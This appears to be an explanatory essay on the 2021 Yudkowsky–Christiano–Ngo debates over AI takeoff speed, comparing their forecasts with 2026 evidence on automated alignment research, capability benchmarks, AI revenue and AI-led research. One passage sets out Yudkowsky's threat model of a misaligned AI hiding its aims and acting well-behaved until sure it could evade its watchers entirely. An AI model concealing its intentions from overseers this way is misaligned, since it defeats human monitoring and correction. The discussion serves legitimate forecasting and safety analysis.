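AI success at research mathematics does little to show which of the two positions is right. Ngo wrote in his document that Yudkowsky seemed not to expect AI to become superhuman at theorem-proving and similar work while still far from general. Yudkowsky replied that he was "pretty fine" with an AI proving the Riemann Hypothesis, perhaps the best-known open problem in mathematics, before the world ends. On October 4 Ngo made an advance prediction that "math is like go and therefore can be done shallowly", and Yudkowsky said he also had the sense that mathematics was shallower than science. If both views gave machine proofs of open problems a similar probability, such proofs barely favor either view. It would be more informative to learn whether the systems that find the proofs understand mathematics deeply, as Ngo pictured them, and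 whether they also pursue outcomes outside mathematics.

Alignment research is a better test, since Ngo had named it on the first day as something AI might do before it became dangerous. By 2026 Anthropic, which makes Claude, had put AI agents to work on it in several projects. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) describes an agent that reduces safety failures in language models with very little human involvement. It targeted sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), political bias and a type of jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to break its rules). Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) describes agents that propose ideas, run experiments and try again. They worked on how to train a strong model with supervision only from a weaker one, and Anthropic reports that they did better than human researchers. Humans will be in the weaker model's position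 if they ever have to supervise AI more capable than themselves, so this project is closer than most current research to what Ngo had in mind.

The largest test is Anthropic's August 2026 study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. Claude acted as the researcher and had to find ways to train ten known failures, including deception, sycophancy and giving in to jailbreaks, out of other models. It could test a method and revise it based on the result. For all ten failures, it found fixes that improved scores on the relevant benchmarks without making the models less capable.

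The study measures progress as the share of "safety headroom" closed:

share closed = (new score − old score) ÷ (perfect score − old score)

On deception, Anthropic reports that the automated researchers closed 85% of the gap and human researchers closed 20%. For a hypothetical model that started out honest in 60% of test cases, closing 85% of the gap to full honesty would bring it to 94%, and closing 20% would bring it to 68%. The automated researchers reached their figure through repeated testing, and the paper says they were compared with ideas from experienced researchers, so some of the difference may come from the number of attempts rather than better ideas.

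Anthropic also tested whether the fixes worked in conditions Claude had not been working on. The best methods still worked on benchmarks the researchers had withheld, and under Petri, an auditing tool that puts a model through long simulated conversations designed to bring out bad behaviour. They also worked on larger models, up to 4.5 times the size according to the paper and 4.7 times according to the company's summary.

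Ngo predicted this kind of result, and it happened before any AI took over the world. It also fits poorly with Yudkowsky's September 5 remark placing writing AI code in a more dangerous area than engineering nanomachines, since by 2026 an AI was designing training methods for other AIs while nanomachines remained out of reach. But Yudkowsky was talking about an AI able to solve alignment outright, and the August study is far from that. Humans chose the ten failures and already had tests that could score them, so Claude was working on bounded tasks in Ngo's sense. Someone trying to align a far more capable system may not know what the failure looks like and may not get a second attempt.

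Even for current models, good test scores are an imperfect guide to alignment. In an assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release audits had not led it to expect misalignment as severe as the incidents showed. An automated researcher that improves test scores could leave such misalignment in place.

Soares's notes of September 12, 2021 are also compatible with the result. He wrote that Earth seemed unprepared for the difficulties of aligning laser-like planners, but not for those of aligning shallow systems. If the models in Anthropic's study count as shallow, then fixing their sycophancy is roughly what he would have expected. If Claude counts as deep because it can do research, then a deep system is doing useful alignment work under human direction, which is harder to reconcile with his view. Neither he nor Yudkowsky gave a way to tell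 in advance whether a system is shallow or deep.

In the first session, Yudkowsky said that his model of intelligence rules out "very very little". He said that people with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could build a superintelligence that believes two plus two is five. His claim was about what people will build first, and what they will manage to build in time. Such a view is compatible with many observations, but it gains less support when one of them fits, because it also gave the alternatives a fair amount of probability. Neither man offered probabilities, but suppose that in 2021 Ngo's view gave a result like Anthropic's an 80% chance of appearing by 2026, and Yudkowsky's gave it 40%. The result would then double the odds in favour of Ngo's view, but that would not be enough to persuade someone who started out confident that Yudkowsky was right. The odds would shift much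 further if an AI worked out a method on safe models and the method then held on a system able to deceive the people testing it.

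## Christiano and Yudkowsky on how suddenly AI will transform the world

How much AI can help with alignment depends partly on how long the world has useful AI before it has overwhelming AI. Paul Christiano had argued in his 2018 article "Takeoff Speeds" that this period will last for years. Ngo asked Yudkowsky to respond, and on September 14, 2021 Yudkowsky wrote his objections section by section. Christiano joined the chat that night and they argued until after midnight. They met again on September 20 and 21, when Ajeya Cotra did much of the work of identifying where they differed.

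### A four-year doubling before a one-year doubling

Christiano's test concerns world output, the total value of what the world produces in a year. He predicts that output will double over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within one year. He also expects an eight-year doubling before a two-year one. If output doubles in T years, the average growth rate is:

growth per year = 2^(1/T) − 1

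| Time to double | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| 25 years (roughly the recent pace) | 2.8% |
| 8 years | 9% |
| 4 years | 19% |
| 2 years | 41% |
| 1 year | 100% |

Suppose output starts at 100 and grows 19% a year. After four years it is about 200, and if it then reaches 400 in the fifth year, takeoff was gradual. Now suppose output grows 3%, 5%, 10% and 30% in the four years before it doubles in a single year. It has risen only to about 155 before that final year, so takeoff was fast. A "fast" takeoff in Christiano's sense can therefore include a couple of years of visibly extraordinary economic growth before the doubling.

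Christiano intended the threshold to describe a change more abrupt than any in history. A reader told him that AI Impacts, a research project, had found two comparable accelerations in one long-run dataset, around when people began farming. Christiano accepted the correction, though he was somewhat skeptical of the ancient figures.

Christiano was also less committed to the gradual view than his role in the debate suggests. He gave about a 30% chance to a fast takeoff by his own test, and 10–20% to the more extreme kind that Yudkowsky imagines. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus were close to him, giving the four-year doubling a 69% chance of coming first, down about 4% after the debate. Respondents to a small reader survey shifted further toward Yudkowsky, with the median answer going from 5 to 7 on a scale from 1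 (strongly Christiano) to 9 (strongly Yudkowsky).

Yudkowsky expected neither doubling in any ordinary sense. He thought growth would stay at around 5% a year until an AI killed everyone within seconds. If the AI's later conversion of the solar system counts as output, he was willing to argue that no four-year doubling would come before it. He also objected to Christiano's remark that slow takeoff means AI has a larger impact sooner. The remark holds only if both sides expect superintelligence on the same date, and Yudkowsky pointed out that the date each side expects depends on its beliefs about how intelligence scales.

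The speed of AI takeoff affects which preparations make sense. In a gradual takeoff, researchers can experiment on systems slightly below human level, and governments have time to react, but many competing actors shape the outcome. In a fast takeoff, alignment theory has to be ready in advance, and whoever builds the first system controls what happens next. Neither man thought a gradual takeoff was safe. Christiano said the danger of misaligned AI was almost unrelated to takeoff speed, and that a fast takeoff mainly makes early preparation more useful.

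### Why Christiano expects a warning

Christiano observes that worse versions of a technology come before good ones. Before anybody has an incredibly powerful AI, somebody will have a merely very powerful one, which should already transform the world. He adds that if a company can raise some sum to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it was almost certainly worthwhile for someone to raise half as much for an AI that could merely transform the world, and collect six months of absurd profits. Investors who see this coming will fund the intermediate steps.

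Christiano also thinks that crowded fields advance smoothly. In a neglected field, a single good team can make a large advance because nobody has made the easy improvements yet. Once thousands of people are spending billions of dollars on the same goal, progress becomes the sum of many small gains. He thinks new ideas usually start out worse than whatever they will replace. In a large field, people notice a new idea and invest in it well before it takes the lead, so an observer can plot the progress of both approaches and estimate when the new one will overtake the old. He gave solar power, digital computers and deep learning as examples. He acknowledged that a private project can put in 20 person-years of work before it announces anything, which outsiders will see as a sudden jump.

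Christiano applied the same reasoning to AI that improves AI. Suppose human researchers double the ability of AI systems every year. AI will at first be worse at this work than people, and will take over when it is about as fast. The doublings might then take one year, one year, six months, three months and so on. He asked why AI would overtake humans only once it could double its ability in ten seconds, rather than when it could do so in a year.

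The doublings after the handover add up to less time than one might expect:

6 + 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + … = 12 months

In theory, ability grows without limit within a year of the handover, although physical limits would prevent this in practice. Christiano called a sequence like this, with no earlier effect on the physical economy, the most extreme fast takeoff he found plausible. So his gradualism is mostly a claim about the years before the handover, when AI already does much of the research and everyone can see it.

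Cotra asked both men how likely they thought an AI was to go from subhuman to superhuman in two hours rather than two years. Christiano ruled out two hours, because an AI that could make the jump in two years would have come first. He imagined a graph of how long each successive AI system would take to improve itself to superintelligence, and guessed that this time halves every year. Going from two years (17,520 hours) to two hours takes about 13 halvings. On that guess, the two-year system would exist about 13 years before the two-hour system, and would have reached superintelligence long before the two-hour system was built.

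Yudkowsky agreed that the slower system comes first, but doubted that it clearly comes more than two years earlier. Cotra then described what Christiano agreed was probably the most important part of the disagreement. A system like GPT-3, left alone, would never improve itself, so the time it would need to do so is infinite. Yudkowsky expects that time to fall from infinity straight to a small number for later systems, while Christiano expects it to fall to a large number first and then shrink.

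### Almost critical

Yudkowsky replied that something can contain nearly all of a technology and have almost none of its effect. He used nuclear reactors to illustrate this. If each neutron leads on average to k neutrons in the next generation, then after n generations:

neutrons = starting number × k^n

After 10,000 generations, a reactor with k = 0.999 has only about one neutron left for every 22,000 it started with, while a reactor with k = 1.001 has about 22,000 for every one it started with. The two values of k differ by only a fifth of a percent. Yudkowsky said that an almost critical pile did precede the first critical one in Chicago, but only by about an hour. He thought AI that improves itself might pass through its own middle stage in a month or even an hour.

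The example shows that a smooth change in design can produce an abrupt change in results, but not that AI research has such a threshold or that AI would cross it quickly. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* points out that AI has no equivalent of the neutrons that a reactor loses. Any system that keeps finding ways to improve itself is critical in some sense, and what matters is how long each improvement takes. Human and AI researchers can also share the work. If the human labor needed for a breakthrough falls to a thousandth of an hour, eliminating the rest makes little difference.

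Another reader thought the two were talking past each other, since continuous systems can have sharp transitions, as water does when it boils. Christiano answered that his own models contain such transitions. He wanted Yudkowsky to provide a model in which AI goes from much slower than humans to much faster without spending any time in between.

Yudkowsky had a separate reason to expect sudden effects even if ability grows smoothly. An AI that could hide only 95% of what it was doing would expect to get caught, so it would do nothing suspicious until it was sure it could hide everything. Until it acted, people watching it would see a well-behaved system. This argument assumes that the AI already has aims its makers wouldn't like, so it can't persuade someone who expects alignment to go reasonably well.

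### An insight that everyone has missed

Yudkowsky objects to the crowded-field argument with an idea from the investor Peter Thiel, who holds that innovation depends on "secrets", discoverable facts about the world that few people know. Yudkowsky reads "Takeoff Speeds" as describing a world without secrets, where everyone knows which path leads to AGI and how much it will pay, and invests as soon as it becomes profitable. In that world, nobody can put $1 billion into the decisive method before someone else has put $100 million into it.

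Yudkowsky thought real technology rarely develops like this. Many people were spending money on ways to travel when the Wright brothers built their aircraft, and companies were investing billions in better software when about 15 people at DeepMind, using Google's chips, built AlphaGo. In neither case had general demand led others to the same invention. He thought a trillion dollars of AI research could similarly miss something, and that the system that ends the world might come from a strange prototype outside the main line of research.

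Christiano replied that the Wright brothers' machine had to become much better before it mattered economically, and that it attracted an industry as it improved. He said that innovations seldom have large effects on arrival, and that almost nobody could name a technology with the kind of impact Yudkowsky expected. He considered the atomic bomb the most extreme plausible case. The United States accounted for about 35% of the world's spending on munitions, and the Manhattan Project took a couple of percent of that American total. Even so, he thought the bomb would have needed a few more years and tens of billions more dollars to significantly improve destruction per dollar.

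Yudkowsky answered that from the point of view of an industry, one could draw a graph that makes nuclear weapons look like business as usual too. He said he expected AGI to be different from earlier technologies, and that he would be much less worried if it were like coal or even nuclear weapons.

A reader raised the more awkward objection that Christiano's argument depends on where one draws the boundary of a field. Flight was fairly crowded in 1903, counting balloons and airships, but powered flight was not. If a small group reached transformative AI with some "Technology X", a gradualist could say afterwards that AI was crowded but Technology X was not. The best reply was that jumps in narrow fields average out in broad ones, so a project that rivals the whole world economy would need a far bigger jump than any startup has made. The reader accepted that averaging makes progress smoother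 but doubted that it removes the jumps entirely, because a few innovations have much more impact than the rest. The Manhattan Project may have been a modest part of military research and still have mattered more than all the rest of that research.

Bensinger raised a related puzzle. An undiscovered algorithm that can do science at a human level with modest computation either exists or doesn't, and it isn't obvious that we can learn which from the history of other inventions. Christiano can reply that the same was true of every earlier technology, and large jumps were still rare. That is a reasonable basis for giving such a jump a low probability, but a much weaker one for a probability near zero, and his 30% for a fast takeoff suggests he agreed.

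Yudkowsky was not certain that AGI would depend on a secret. He could imagine it coming from work that many people were already pursuing, through many small innovations like those in chip manufacturing. But he objected to treating this as the default, and he thought everybody would die in that case too.

### Regulation and the wrong kind of evidence

Much of the disagreement about world output was about the economy rather than AI. Yudkowsky thought the economy had become very bad at accepting improvements. Researchers can design a vaccine in a day and then spend years getting permission to sell it. Rich countries restrict housing construction, and a car that drives itself in 99% of situations is almost worthless unless someone builds a city for it. He said that cleverness is rewarded only when there is enough of it to get around the rules. For example, e-gold, an earlier digital currency,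 ran into legal trouble, and it took the invention of Bitcoin to get around the law. In his view, an AI that takes over the world doesn't need regulatory approval, so its effect can arrive all at once after years in which growth barely changed.

Cotra replied that regulation affects some industries much more than others. Google was already using machine learning to divide work among its chips, and programmers had begun using Codex, OpenAI's code-writing model. Large gains could come from chip design, manufacturing and shipping, which rarely deal with the public. Christiano added that nobody expects explosive growth to start in housing or healthcare. He expected it in factories, robots, solar panels and data centers, and thought hardware and software would make up 10–20% of world output by the time AI took over its own improvement.

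Yudkowsky conceded that a rise in output of only 10% would start to look like part of a rapid takeoff if it came from the production of computing capacity quadrupling from 2.5% of the economy. But he maintained that world output as a whole was a strange thing to care about.

Christiano considered this the most useful result of the first evening. He had assumed that anyone who expects world-ending AI to appear out of nowhere must expect the same of products worth $100 billion a year. He now understood that Yudkowsky did not expect this of products, because regulation and general sluggishness would hold them back. The four-year test therefore depends on both whether the technology advances smoothly and whether the economy adopts it. Even if Yudkowsky was wrong about the first, the test could fail because he was right about the second.

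### Go, chess and curves drawn afterwards

The example they argued about most was AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Yudkowsky considered it a clear break in the trend. Christiano thought Yudkowsky overestimated the jump, and on September 21 he tried to measure it. Go players measure differences in strength in stones, the size of the head start that makes a game even. Programs had gained roughly one stone a year since 1980, and by 2012 they had reached a good amateur level. About four years later, the first version of AlphaGo was 4–5 stones stronger, close to the old rate. Its successor, AlphaZero, gained about eight more. Christiano discounted part of this because DeepMind had used much more computing power, and concluded that AlphaZero was five or six years ahead of schedule.

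Yudkowsky distrusted the unit. He suspected that somebody had looked back and "fiddled" until they found a measure that made events look predictable, and said the obvious choice was Elo, a rating based on game results. On that scale, a player rated 200 points above an opponent can expect to take about three quarters of the points. Christiano then did the sum in Elo:

3,200 points gained since 2012 ÷ 200 points a year = 16 years of progress

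Those 16 years of progress had taken about five years, which put AlphaZero 11 years ahead of the earlier trend. Christiano lowered this to about ten years to account for hardware and for the way self-play exaggerates ratings, and agreed that ten was "just a lot bigger than 5". He also noted that the graph of earlier Go progress dated from 2014, before AlphaGo, so nobody had drawn it to fit the later results.

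The correction favored Yudkowsky, but it didn't change Christiano's explanation, which was that very few people had worked on computer Go before a large, well-funded laboratory took it up. Chess, where the effort was greater and lasted longer, is one of the gradualists' better cases. Yudkowsky guessed that the chess curve would bend upward with IBM's Deep Blue, level off, and jump again with AlphaZero. Christiano pointed him to a record of chess programs' ratings by year, and *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes progress in chess engines as gradual and well-behaved. Christiano said that takeoff would be extremely fast if AI's ability to improve AI developed the way AlphaZero did, but he didn't believe that people would neglect AI research as they had neglected Go.

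How surprising AlphaGo was at the time is also less clear than either man assumed. Yudkowsky recalled that expert forecasters had given it a 20% chance against Lee Sedol. Readers who checked found that two forecasting sites had put its chances at 64% and 65% just before the match. By then, however, DeepMind had announced AlphaGo's victory over the European champion, Fan Hui. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom had written that programs might beat the world champion in about a decade if progress continued at the current rate, but it took two years. AlphaGo's win was therefore a modest surprise to people who followed the news in early 2016, though a bigger one to people who had followed the trend in 2014.

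GPT-3 led to a similar quarrel among readers. Matthew Barnett pointed out that the GPT models had more or less continued an existing trend on a perplexity benchmark, which measures how badly a model predicts the next word. The writer Gwern answered that nobody could tell from the trend at what perplexity a model would become useful. If models improve by one point a year, and the step from 80 to 79 happens to be the one that lets them take over the world, the takeover is sudden even though the graph is smooth. Yudkowsky called the use of such graphs a shell game, in which people point to a smooth line and then promise that something else will be smooth. "Trend lines permit anything", he told Christiano, because one can always look back and find a line that ends where reality went.

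Christiano replied that he was willing to forecast revenue, jobs, benchmark scores or any other quantity Yudkowsky named, and that the complaint had little force if Yudkowsky could not name one. Yudkowsky has a point that a smooth measure is of limited help until somebody has worked out how it relates to the abilities that matter. Christiano also has a point, because an argument that applies to every possible trend gives no reason to expect a jump at any particular time. Their attempts to settle this with wagers were long and mostly unsuccessful, though they eventually led to the Olympiad bet.

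### From chimpanzees to humans

Yudkowsky returned most often to human evolution. With Ngo he had used it to argue that the same abilities can serve very different tasks, and with Christiano he used it to argue that such abilities can arrive suddenly. Chimpanzees share most of our biology but have less than a tenth of our impact. Since selection had time to add only a limited number of genes, Yudkowsky concluded that some small changes to a mind must open up many abilities at once. If such changes exist for brains, AI developers might come across one too.

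*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* compares the timing of human evolution with that of AI. About seven million years separate chimpanzees and humans, out of some 500 million years of animal evolution since the Cambrian period. The same fraction of AI's history since the 1950s is about one year. A chimpanzee-level AI probably couldn't double world output, so if AI followed the same timetable, takeoff would be fast by Christiano's test. The comparison is forced, as the article says, but it shows why Yudkowsky found the example so important.

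Christiano answered that evolution was not selecting for science, technology or the accumulation of culture. An optimization process improves steadily at whatever it optimizes, but other abilities can change abruptly as a side effect. Chimpanzees had little to gain from being slightly better at science, so simple changes that would have helped went unused until a lineage benefited from them. AI companies, however, want useful systems and will make any simple change that helps as soon as they find it. The article compares evolution to a company that makes excellent products for years before setting up a sales department. Its sales then soar, but only because it had overlooked something obvious.

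Yudkowsky agreed that developers are aiming for generality and that the curve should therefore look somewhat different, but he replied that this is only a reason to doubt the precedent, not a reason to expect a smooth curve. He argued that AI could still find whatever made humans so general, and might do so before shallower systems have time to double the economy. This objection is fair but limited. Christiano's reply weakens the evidence for a jump but adds little evidence against one, so he has to rely on the record of other technologies for that.

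### Bigger brains or better ones

Cotra asked what would change if the step from chimpanzees to humans came mostly from brain size. Yudkowsky said that would be a very different world, in which intelligence was less scary because more of the same ingredient predictably gave more of the same result. He didn't believe we live in that world. He argued that if larger brains were reliably useful, dinosaurs should have evolved them first, since a big brain uses a smaller share of a big animal's energy. Elephants have brains three or four times the weight of ours but have not developed technology. He inferred that our ancestors had better "algorithms", so each added neuron helped them more.

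Cotra pointed out that elephants have fewer synapses, the connections between neurons, and that selection for intelligence may have been weak in most environments. Christiano added that birds do a great deal with very small brains. Most animals don't have such small, smart brains even though they are biologically possible, so one can't assume that every available improvement will evolve. He noted that brain size had been increasing faster and faster among both birds and primates well before humans appeared. If something began to scale, it seems to have done so long before the split from chimpanzees.

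Cotra then noticed that Yudkowsky's arguments were evidence of important changes between dinosaurs and humans, which nobody disputed, but didn't establish a major change between chimpanzees and humans, which she had asked about. Yudkowsky apologized for misreading the question and replied that his model did not require the later change in the same way. He still expected many genetic changes to brain circuits during the last few million years, though he held this less strongly. This substantially qualified a case that was supposed to show a jump at the very end.

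Christiano also had an argument from differences between individual people. Among humans, larger brains go with somewhat higher scores on intelligence tests. He extended that relationship down to the brain size of a chimpanzee, allowed for modest adaptations to culture, and got a difference of about four standard deviations. On the usual scale, that is:

100 − 4 × 15 = IQ 40

Christiano had expected chimpanzees to fall far below this line. They seemed to be in roughly the right region, so he took the brain-size explanation more seriously. Yudkowsky thought the comparison was plainly wrong, because most people with an IQ of 40 have damaged brains, which are different from small ones. Enough damage puts a person in a coma, far less capable than any chimpanzee. Christiano accepted the general point, and replied that an extrapolated gap of four standard deviations is enormous in any case. The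 estimate extends a weak relationship far outside the measured range, to a brain about a third of the size, so it isn't strong evidence. It is at most a reason to be less certain that humans have some special component that chimpanzees lack.

Christiano said Carl Shulman had convinced him that even a large planet of apes would not reach space, but he still attributed this more to their lack of domestication and culture than to their intelligence. Yudkowsky said that what humans do is not just "scaled-up chimpstuff".

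Near the end of this exchange, Christiano said he could accept that one change as large as the invention of the transformer, the design behind the GPT models, occurred between our small-brained ancestors and us, provided Yudkowsky accepted about ten such changes earlier. Yudkowsky asked about 27 recent changes and 243 earlier ones. Christiano's first answer was "sure", and Yudkowsky wrote that he was again confused about the cruxes. Cotra suggested that Christiano expects the big innovations to come early, while a technology is still poor, followed by a long period of scaling and routine improvement. Christiano thought that was about right, and said it fitted evolution as well as the history of machines.

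### The evidence by late 2026

World output has not yet doubled within four years or within one, so Christiano's test remains unresolved. AI progress in the meantime is easier to judge. Epoch AI, a research organization, combines many benchmarks into a single Capabilities Index. Its *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives scores of 125.8 for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 142.3 for OpenAI's o1, from December 2024. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and Epoch AI's *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) gives that model, OpenAI's newest, a score of 167. The best score rose by around 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before, and the gain from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra was about 16 points a year.

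This line bends but doesn't jump. Christiano expected performance to rise like this, and the reader who argued for Technology X had expected new ideas to show up as a change of slope. Yudkowsky had said that smooth lines might continue until the end, so this one is little evidence against his view. The index also averages many tests, which hides the kind of jumps in particular abilities that Gwern was talking about.

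METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures something closer to usefulness. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled human would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time. It was about three and a half minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) estimated that the time horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019. A later correction lowered the time horizons of recent models by up to a fifth, and other estimates from 2026 give a doubling time of about four months.

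The time-horizon curve has been steep and fairly regular, but METR (May 2026) says in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours in February. If the horizon doubled every four months, it would reach about 48 hours in October, three times that limit. A sudden jump and a continued trend would both appear as "more than 16 hours", so the best measure of the disputed quantity can't currently distinguish Yudkowsky's view from Christiano's.

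AI revenue fits Christiano's view better than Yudkowsky's. In 2021 Christiano guessed that a product like Codex would start below $10 million a year and then double annually, and he said that if AI as a whole stayed small, this would be significant evidence for Yudkowsky. AI has not stayed small, and *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (Sherwood News, 2026) reports that the company's annualized revenue rose from $6 billion in 2024 to over $20 billion in 2025. *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (Axios, September 2026) relies on unnamed sources, so its figure is less certain. If that figure is right, revenue has more than tripled twice, which is faster than Christiano guessed but does not include a single enormous jump.

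Yudkowsky had not ruled this out either. He said he would expect any big jump in income to come from a lightly regulated business like Codex, and he could picture a hundred-billion-dollar AI industry before the end. The amounts are still small beside a world economy of more than $100 trillion, which fits both his prediction and the early years of Christiano's curve.

The share of AI research done by AI bears most directly on their disagreement. Christiano said in 2021 that coding assistants would be bad, then slightly less bad, and would greatly speed up programming before anything decisive happened. He expected AI to automate AI research gradually. Yudkowsky replied that AI doing all of the research sounded like something that happens after the end of the world, and that he would not be surprised if Codex stagnated for five years or took a massive leap in two. *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic,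 June 2026) reports that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged. In a September post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development under human supervision. This is the intermediate stage that Christiano predicted and Yudkowsky merely allowed for, so it is moderate evidence for Christiano.

But the 26% was under 1% in February. An engineer who looked only at this figure would have seen AI lead almost none of the work for years and then a quarter of it within six months, which is much closer to what Yudkowsky described. The company used its own models to make the ratings, and a task's rating can change from "helps" to "leads" all at once after a long period of gradual improvement. Even so, anyone waiting for this number to rise would have had only six months' warning.

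Whether the feedback has begun to speed up progress is another matter. Christiano's benchmark was an AI that makes the whole system of humans and AI twice as good at further AI research. Suppose that the work Claude leads took no time at all and the rest took as long as before:

speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − 0.26) ≈ 1.35

By this simple calculation, AI would have to do half of the work before research went twice as fast. The real gain from 26% is smaller because supervision takes time, though AI help with the remaining tasks would raise it. Epoch's index rose at nearly its earlier rate while Claude's share grew, so the index does not yet show a clear effect from the loop. Christiano's sequence of six months, three months and so on starts only when AI contributes about as much as people do, and Yudkowsky's threshold could come before or after that point.

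## The search for bets, and the one about the Mathematical Olympiad

Christiano wanted to bet partly because he was annoyed. Yudkowsky kept saying that reality surprises people who reason the way Christiano does, and Christiano thought this was nonsense. He replied that if his reasoning worked so badly, Yudkowsky should be able to name a future event it would get wrong. He accepted that they might agree about everything that happens before AGI, but said that in that case Yudkowsky couldn't keep claiming that the evidence was already on his side.

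Yudkowsky was willing to look for bets but expected the search to go badly. He pointed out that someone who expects smooth growth until the end and someone who expects a sharp break will both forecast next year by extending this year's trend, so their forecasts will usually match.

### Why the terms kept failing

In late September 2021 Cotra suggested a bet on a basket of benchmarks. Performance on many benchmarks rises fairly predictably as models get larger, so the bet could be on whether more than a certain number would beat their trend within two or three years. Yudkowsky was nervous about how they would define a break in the trend. He also expected popular benchmarks to stay on trend because people train their systems to do well on them, even if the underlying ability doesn't keep up. He thought people's own sense of how intelligent a system is would be harder to fool, but also much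 harder to bet on.

Yudkowsky imagined how negotiating a bet with Christiano would go. He would point out that AI was taking less and less time to go from human to superhuman level at each new task. Christiano would call this a fine trend and bet on it continuing, and Yudkowsky would protest that it was his trend.

Christiano was also happy to bet against published forecasts about machine learning, and Shulman pointed them to a tournament on Metaculus. Yudkowsky said he would give Christiano credit for beating good forecasters, since that would show that Christiano's way of thinking worked at all. But the two could bet against each other only on a question where Christiano disagreed with the forecasters in a direction Yudkowsky thought was wrong, and they didn't find one.

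They also cared about different quantities. Christiano and Shulman drew on the history of other technologies, including the sizes of ships and bridges, and Ngo suggested that these technologies resemble AI in how competitive innovation is. Yudkowsky didn't think bridge lengths had anything to do with AGI. He considered investing his $6,000 retirement account as Christiano or Shulman recommended, so that he would notice if their style of reasoning produced amazing results.

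### Signs of living in Christiano's world

Yudkowsky preferred to start from the two endings and work backwards, asking which events would feel more like one story than the other. He named several that his own view allowed but that he thought were likelier in Christiano's world:

- The world economy doubles in some four-year period before the world ends.
- Somebody spends $10 trillion on training a single AI model.
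- Ordinary, fairly good programmers earn $10 million a year (he had said $20 million in September).

He added that even a training run costing more than $50 billion would feel a little more like Christiano's world.

Christiano did not recognize all of this as his view. He didn't expect many programmers ever to earn $10 million. He thought nobody would spend $10 trillion on one model until people had already faced the risk from misaligned AI, and he assumed Yudkowsky also expected society to spend that much eventually. He suggested milder versions, such as training runs costing $1 billion, because evidence usually weakens a view modestly instead of refuting it.

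Christiano was happy to bet on growth. He proposed a probability above 25% that the world would see four consecutive years of more than 10% real growth before 2045, with automation as the obvious cause. Four years of 10% growth raise output by 46%, so this is easier to reach than a doubling. It was harder to decide when Yudkowsky would win. Yudkowsky could win before 2045 only if the end of the world looked too close to leave time for four such years, for example if output grew 50% in one year after growing less than 10% the year before. Christiano called it "kind of unsatisfying" to pay out just before the end.

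Yudkowsky had complained in September that his list included events that would support Christiano's view but none that would support his own. He asked which events would make Christiano worry about being wrong. Christiano said he would worry if AI could run an automated factory that builds factories but this had only mild economic effects, or if AI could fully replace programmers while total investment in improving it was still small. He would also worry if DeepMind demonstrated a system worth perhaps ten times what the company had spent on research. These are reasonable signs, but most of them require AI far beyond that of 2021, so they were little use for a bet that would settle soon.

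A machine proof of the Riemann Hypothesis looked like a more promising bet, because Yudkowsky thought it might well come before any economic boom. Christiano gave a one-third chance that the proof would come before growth reached a sustained 7% a year, and guessed that Yudkowsky's figure was above 90%. Yudkowsky replied that his figure was more like 65% if AGI was a long way off and 40% if it came within about five years. He was mainly confident that the growth would not happen. If his figure was 65%, a proof would roughly double the odds in favor of his view, but if it was 40%, a proof would barely change them. The next day Christiano said a proof wouldn't surprise him much.

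### An idea worth four times the computing power

On September 24 they came closer to a real disagreement. Christiano said he would be surprised if a clever innovation did more good than spending four times as much on computation. Yudkowsky asked whether the transformer would have been an exception when it came out. Christiano checked the original paper and found that it would have been, at least for translation. The paper's figures suggested a gain of about 100 times for English to German and about 10 times for English to French.

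Christiano counted this as evidence against his view and was still surprised by the size of the gain. But he expected such gains to shrink as a field grows, and thought machine translation was already too crowded for another one. He would count it as significant evidence against his view if DeepMind beat Google Brain, then a separate Google laboratory, by a factor of ten in computation on translation the following year. Yudkowsky did expect more innovations as large as the transformer, so they had finally found a point on which their expectations differed.

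They then tried to turn this into a bet by imagining that in 2023 DeepMind releases a translator nearly as good as a human, with a graph showing that it matched the previous best system using a twelfth of the training computation. Christiano wanted to know how good Google's own translator would be by then, and whether the market was large compared with the cost of the research. Both worried about measurement, since companies might not publish the figures for an expensive model, and nobody would spend ten times the cost of a large model just to settle their bet. Christiano had to leave, and they did not agree on terms.

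### The Atari paper

On November 3, Yudkowsky thought he had found a result that contradicted Christiano's view outright. A new system, EfficientZero, had reportedly learned to play Atari games from 100,000 frames, while DeepMind's MuZero had trained on 200 million. If those figures were comparable, the improvement was up to 2,000-fold.

They were not comparable. Gwern estimated that the most efficient version of MuZero would need only about four times as many frames as EfficientZero to play equally well. Christiano guessed that this kind of learning had improved by a factor of four in one year, two in the next and four in the year after, and said that such a sequence didn't trouble him. Karnofsky then asked why the argument had continued after Gwern's estimate. Yudkowsky agreed that it should have paused there, since a fourfold gain over two years is the standard speed of software improvement.

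On November 26 he told Christiano that "you win a Bayes point", though both agreed that the point was small and its exact size uncertain. Christiano's argument for the point applies to the whole debate. If one person expects boring outcomes and the other expects exciting ones, the first should get some credit every time the outcome is boring. People rarely track this because nobody starts a discussion about a paper that turned out as expected.

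They had also asked each other about 2024. Christiano's median forecast was that machine translation would be about as good as an above-average bilingual person typing as fast as they could, and would bring little profit. Yudkowsky had been about to predict little profit too.

### How they arrived at the Olympiad

The bet finally came out of comments on LessWrong. Christiano had mentioned that theorem-proving might become a useful indicator of progress, because researchers can test large models on it without spending billions of dollars. Yudkowsky said he might be more optimistic than Christiano about theorem-proving, and that he "would not be surprised at all" by a series of shocking headlines in 2023 followed by success at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) in 2024.

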